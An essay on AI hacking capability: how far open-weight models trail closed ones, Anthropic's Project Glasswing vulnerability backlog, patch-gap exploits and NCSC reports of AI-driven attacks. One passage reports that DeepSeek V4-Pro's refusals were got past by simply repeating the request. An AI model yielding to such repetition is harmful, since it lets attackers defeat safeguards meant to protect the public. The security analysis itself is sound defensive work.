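The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023, and in July 2026 it published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. The main test was 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography, breaking into websites and working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

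GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran the models on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack on a company that it used to test Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got only as far there as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. It had measured gaps of six to ten months in unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025.

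The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal.

AISI did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It had few simulated networks to test them on, and nobody was defending those networks. When a model got stuck, the testers could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill or had lost its way in a long task. The study covers only hacking, so the gap in biology might be different. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had measured. AISI did not know whether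 open models would repeat those advances as quickly.

By November, an open-weight model had apparently matched a closed model released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's latest open-weight model did about as well as Anthropic's closed one on three new simulated networks. These networks had stronger security than the earlier ones, and neither model completed the hardest. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as an online service in October and published the weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap between open-weight and closed models had broadly held.

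Other estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI combines several hacking tests into one index, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the best open model on that index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. Epoch published that figure in October, before Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro. The gap may be smaller on general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December.

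If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, Mythos Preview, defenders had about seven months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the arrival of an open model of that standard. They will probably face another such deadline soon. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with better security, whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. With their safeguards off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026), the median successful attack with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects open models to reach a comparable level during 2027.

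These gaps are an upper limit on the time defenders have. Most defenders could not use Mythos Preview in April, and some attackers do not wait for open models because they can buy stolen or resold access to closed ones.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders use its model Claude Mythos Preview before other companies built equally capable ones, which it expected to happen soon. The model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities and writing programs to exploit them, and Anthropic decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, explains that no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Releasing one without them would let almost anyone exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily than before.

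About 50 organisations got access, including Cloudflare, Cisco, Oracle and at least one bank. Most of them build or maintain software that the internet and other essential services depend on. Within about a month, Anthropic and these partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical.

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, the model found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched the flaw. Anthropic's public list of findings also includes a critical vulnerability in OpenSSL, the library that had the Heartbleed bug.

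After the model flags a possible vulnerability, one of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic sends unchecked findings directly to maintainers who prefer them. The maintainers then have to understand the problem, write a fix and release it, usually within 90 days. Many of them are volunteers, they were already receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

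Anthropic publishes running totals for the open-source part of the project. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post by an Oracle engineer, records the earliest totals, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
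| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Maintainers patched 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, or about 3.2 a day. At that rate they would need about 1,375 days, or nearly four years, to patch the remaining 4,458. This assumes Anthropic reports no new flaws, but it was reporting about 21 a day. Over a gap of four to seven months, maintainers would patch between 400 and 700 flaws at 3.2 a day, or 9 to 15 per cent of the backlog.

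### Why these counts are rough

Some of the 4,458 flaws may never need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an outside check, and some of these are probably mistaken. Others describe real bugs that a maintainer has good reason to leave alone, for example because the faulty code never runs in practice. The outside firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Garrity of VulnCheck doubts that maintainers would agree with so high a figure. The lead developer of curl, a widely used program, accepted only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview reported in it.

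Anthropic removed many duplicate reports and some withdrawn findings from its November count (*About this dashboard*, 2026), so the total for reported flaws was lower in November than in October. If the May total also contained duplicates, the true number of new reports since then is higher than the table suggests.

Patches are hard to count as well. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic has to search the code for the fix, so it probably misses some. Its records are also inconsistent. Around the end of August, Garrity found that the dashboard listed 421 flaws as patched, while the detailed ledger behind it marked only 202 as fixed. If the dashboard is right, maintainers made about three patches a day both before and after that date. If the ledger is closer to the truth, the backlog would take even longer than four years to clear.

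A simple count also gives a trivial flaw the same weight as a disastrous one. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws rated high or critical (14 per cent), but only 22 of the other 1,066 (2 per cent). They were dealing with the serious flaws first, so the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. The ratings are not very reliable, though. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

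Anthropic reported in May that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. This average can include only flaws that already have a patch, so it does not rule out a backlog of several years. At the time, 455 of the 530 serious flaws had no patch, although many of the reports were only a few weeks old.

These problems are unlikely to change the main result. Even if half of the unpatched reports were worthless and maintainers had made twice as many patches as were counted, the backlog would take almost a year to clear.

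### Software that gets repaired quickly

Companies that repair their own software have been much faster. In May Anthropic reported that customers using its Claude Security tool had patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. These customers could change their own code without waiting for a volunteer to reply. Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle said it was finding and fixing vulnerabilities several times faster than before.

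Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had particularly good results. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026. Mythos Preview had found 271 bugs for a single version of the browser. Mozilla connected the model to its existing automatic systems for testing bugs and removing duplicates, and it already had staff to review and release the patches.

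Pesoli and colleagues explain the difference between Mozilla and a small volunteer project with a model of costs. Suppose an AI system produces *N* possible vulnerabilities, of which a share *s* are real. It costs *G* to generate them all and *V* to check them, *R* to prepare patches and tests for the real ones, and *T* for maintainers to review and release the patches. The cost of each accepted fix is then

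(*G* + *V* + *R* + *T*) / (*N* × *s*).

In a hypothetical case, a model reports 1,000 possible vulnerabilities at $20 each, and 900 are real. If people earn $100 an hour and spend one hour checking each report and ten hours repairing each real vulnerability, the total cost is $1,020,000, or about $1,133 per fix. If the model's work were free, each fix would still cost about $1,111. This illustrates why a better bug-finding model does little for a project that lacks people to make repairs. The cost falls substantially only if AI also writes and tests the patches and maintainers trust it enough to spend less time on review.

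Large projects can add that capacity. The Linux kernel's developers patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October 2026, according to Richard Horne, chief executive of the NCSC. That is more than Anthropic had counted in 680 projects since Glasswing began. Anthropic is now working with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security programme that helps maintainers deal with bug reports.

Defenders also don't have to repair everything, because attackers use only a small share of known vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts that share at 1.3 per cent for vulnerabilities found with AI's help. If the same share applied to the 4,458 flaws in Glasswing's backlog, attackers would eventually use about 60 of them. Defenders could manage 60 urgent repairs, but they don't know which flaws attackers will use. The share may also rise as AI makes attacks easier to write. Even if it stays the same, attackers would exploit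 twice as many vulnerabilities if the number of known ones doubled.

Attackers often get in without exploiting a software vulnerability. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches, in which attackers began by exploiting a vulnerability in 20 per cent of cases, by using stolen or guessed passwords in 22 per cent and by phishing in 16 per cent. Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins, found a higher figure for vulnerabilities, 33 per cent. Patching every known flaw would therefore leave most of these routes open. Criminals may also not need new vulnerabilities, even if they have a model that can find them.

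### From a published patch to an installed one

In open-source software, a patch can help attackers before users have installed it. Developers usually add a fix to the public code before they send an update to users. Anyone can then compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. This used to take an expert a lot of time.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, on security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to Firefox users. The model used the fixes to produce working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

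In this experiment, Mozilla's patch showed the attacker where to look, so the attacker did not need a model that could find vulnerabilities. Projects that publish more patches give attackers more such clues. Firefox updates itself on most computers, so the danger there lasts days or weeks. On a machine that nobody updates, the danger lasts until someone replaces it, as happened with many of the devices that had Heartbleed. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours.

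Many organisations will struggle to work that fast. In September 2026 Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attack either works or fails, so an AI agent can try thousands of times and learn from the results, but it is harder to tell whether a defence has worked. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas a faulty patch can cut off a company's staff from its network. Someone has to approve the patch and take the blame if it goes wrong. AI can therefore speed up the search for a flaw much more than the decision to install a patch.

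### What attackers did in autumn 2026

For most of the year, attacks did not rise in line with the record numbers of patches. Martin reported this in September and again on 3 November, when the NCSC published its annual review (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Horne still expected attacks to increase sharply, because AI could now find weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for years.

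Three weeks later the agency said that the increase had begun. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026) described attacks since September in which AI agents did much of the work. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attackers combined freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to closed models. The most prominent of these hacking programs was Artex, which attackers reportedly used against the European Commission in October. Such programs, like Metasploit before them, were originally meant for security teams testing their own defences.

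The two November statements are compatible if the annual review was about attackers exploiting newly discovered vulnerabilities and the later post was about AI-assisted attacks of every kind. The post supports this reading, since the NCSC had seen no attacks on new kinds of weakness. The AI agents found weaknesses such as forgotten passwords for online services and unprotected connections. They searched more thoroughly than people do, cost little and did not get tired. They were also easy to detect, though that might change. The NCSC thought ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

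People who worry about open weights can point out that they predicted this. Attackers are using downloaded models that no developer can control, and the number of attacks has risen. The models caused harm without discovering anything remarkable, by making it easy to check every system for weaknesses. This mainly helps people in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

People who prefer to repair the targets can point out that these weaknesses all had known remedies. A company that had changed its passwords and installed its updates would have been safe from nearly all of the attacks, whichever model the attacker used. Restricting open models would not have stopped criminals from buying resold access to closed ones. Developers of closed models can shut down the resellers they find, but they evidently had not found them all.

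The NCSC did not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resold access, which makes both arguments harder to weigh. Open weights contributed little to the increase if most attacks used resold access. Even if most used open models, restricting future releases would not affect those attackers, though it might prevent more capable attacks next year.

The reports also pose problems for both sides. Glasswing concentrates on unknown flaws in important software, but the attackers mostly used known weaknesses in badly maintained systems. Maintainers could patch all 4,458 flaws without preventing many of the autumn's attacks. The advice to install updates and protect passwords is decades old, so it is unclear why organisations that have ignored it would follow it within four to seven months.

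The NCSC still expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run, because they own the systems under attack and can change and monitor them. A British government trial that used AI to search its own networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, was similarly hopeful after a month of serious vulnerabilities known as "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he took reports that security teams were overstretched as a sign of "the system working", since more people were trying to patch the internet. He expected the surge in new vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

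### Why biology may be slower

Amodei argued in his July post for Anthropic that, in biology, a model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, whereas defence would take years. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines.

The history of those vaccines mostly supports him. Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus in January 2020, and the American company Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Testing and manufacturing took until December, when US regulators authorised the first two vaccines. The share of people fully vaccinated reached half in the United States in August 2021 and half worldwide around the start of 2022. This was extraordinarily fast for a vaccine, and researchers could build on years of earlier work on related viruses. Even so, the equivalent of a software patch took 11 months to produce and about another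 year to reach half the world's people.

An early warning also helps defenders less against dangerous viruses than against software vulnerabilities. If a closed model can find vulnerabilities in a browser, the browser's maker can use it to find and patch them before an attack. But health officials cannot vaccinate everyone against every dangerous virus a model might design. Work on a vaccine can start only once they know which virus to expect, and they may not find that out until the first patients fall ill.

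There is also no good reason to expect open models to take longer to catch up in biology. A version of gpt-oss that OpenAI deliberately trained to be dangerous scored about as well as o3 on external biology tests. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and the gpt-oss weights that August, a gap of about four months. This is one comparison between two models from the same company, and the dangerous version relied on training that an ordinary user would not have.

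The best counter-evidence is that some biological defences do not depend on vaccines. DNA-screening software, for example, received its first patch within two weeks. Masks and cleaner indoor air work against many airborne viruses, and governments can prepare them without knowing which virus is coming. Equipping buildings and stockpiling masks for a whole population also takes years, but can start before an attack.

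Amodei's comparison also depends on how fast an attacker could work, and the evidence about attackers' speed is much weaker. Someone with good instructions still has to obtain the materials, grow the virus and keep it alive. The altered toxins in Microsoft's study existed only on a computer, and the dangerous version of gpt-oss was worse than human experts at noticing mistakes in laboratory procedures. Better models may have removed some of these obstacles since then. But an attack that takes a skilled person a year of laboratory work gives defenders more time than one that takes an afternoon, if somebody notices the preparations.

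A warning of four to seven months therefore helps some defenders much more than others. Mozilla can repair hundreds of flaws in that time and send the updates to most of its users. The volunteers who maintain smaller open-source projects would patch perhaps a tenth of the flaws Anthropic has reported to them, and the owners of old cameras and printers may patch nothing. DNA companies can update their screening software in time if someone tells them what to look for. A vaccine against a new virus would still be in trials at the end of that period.
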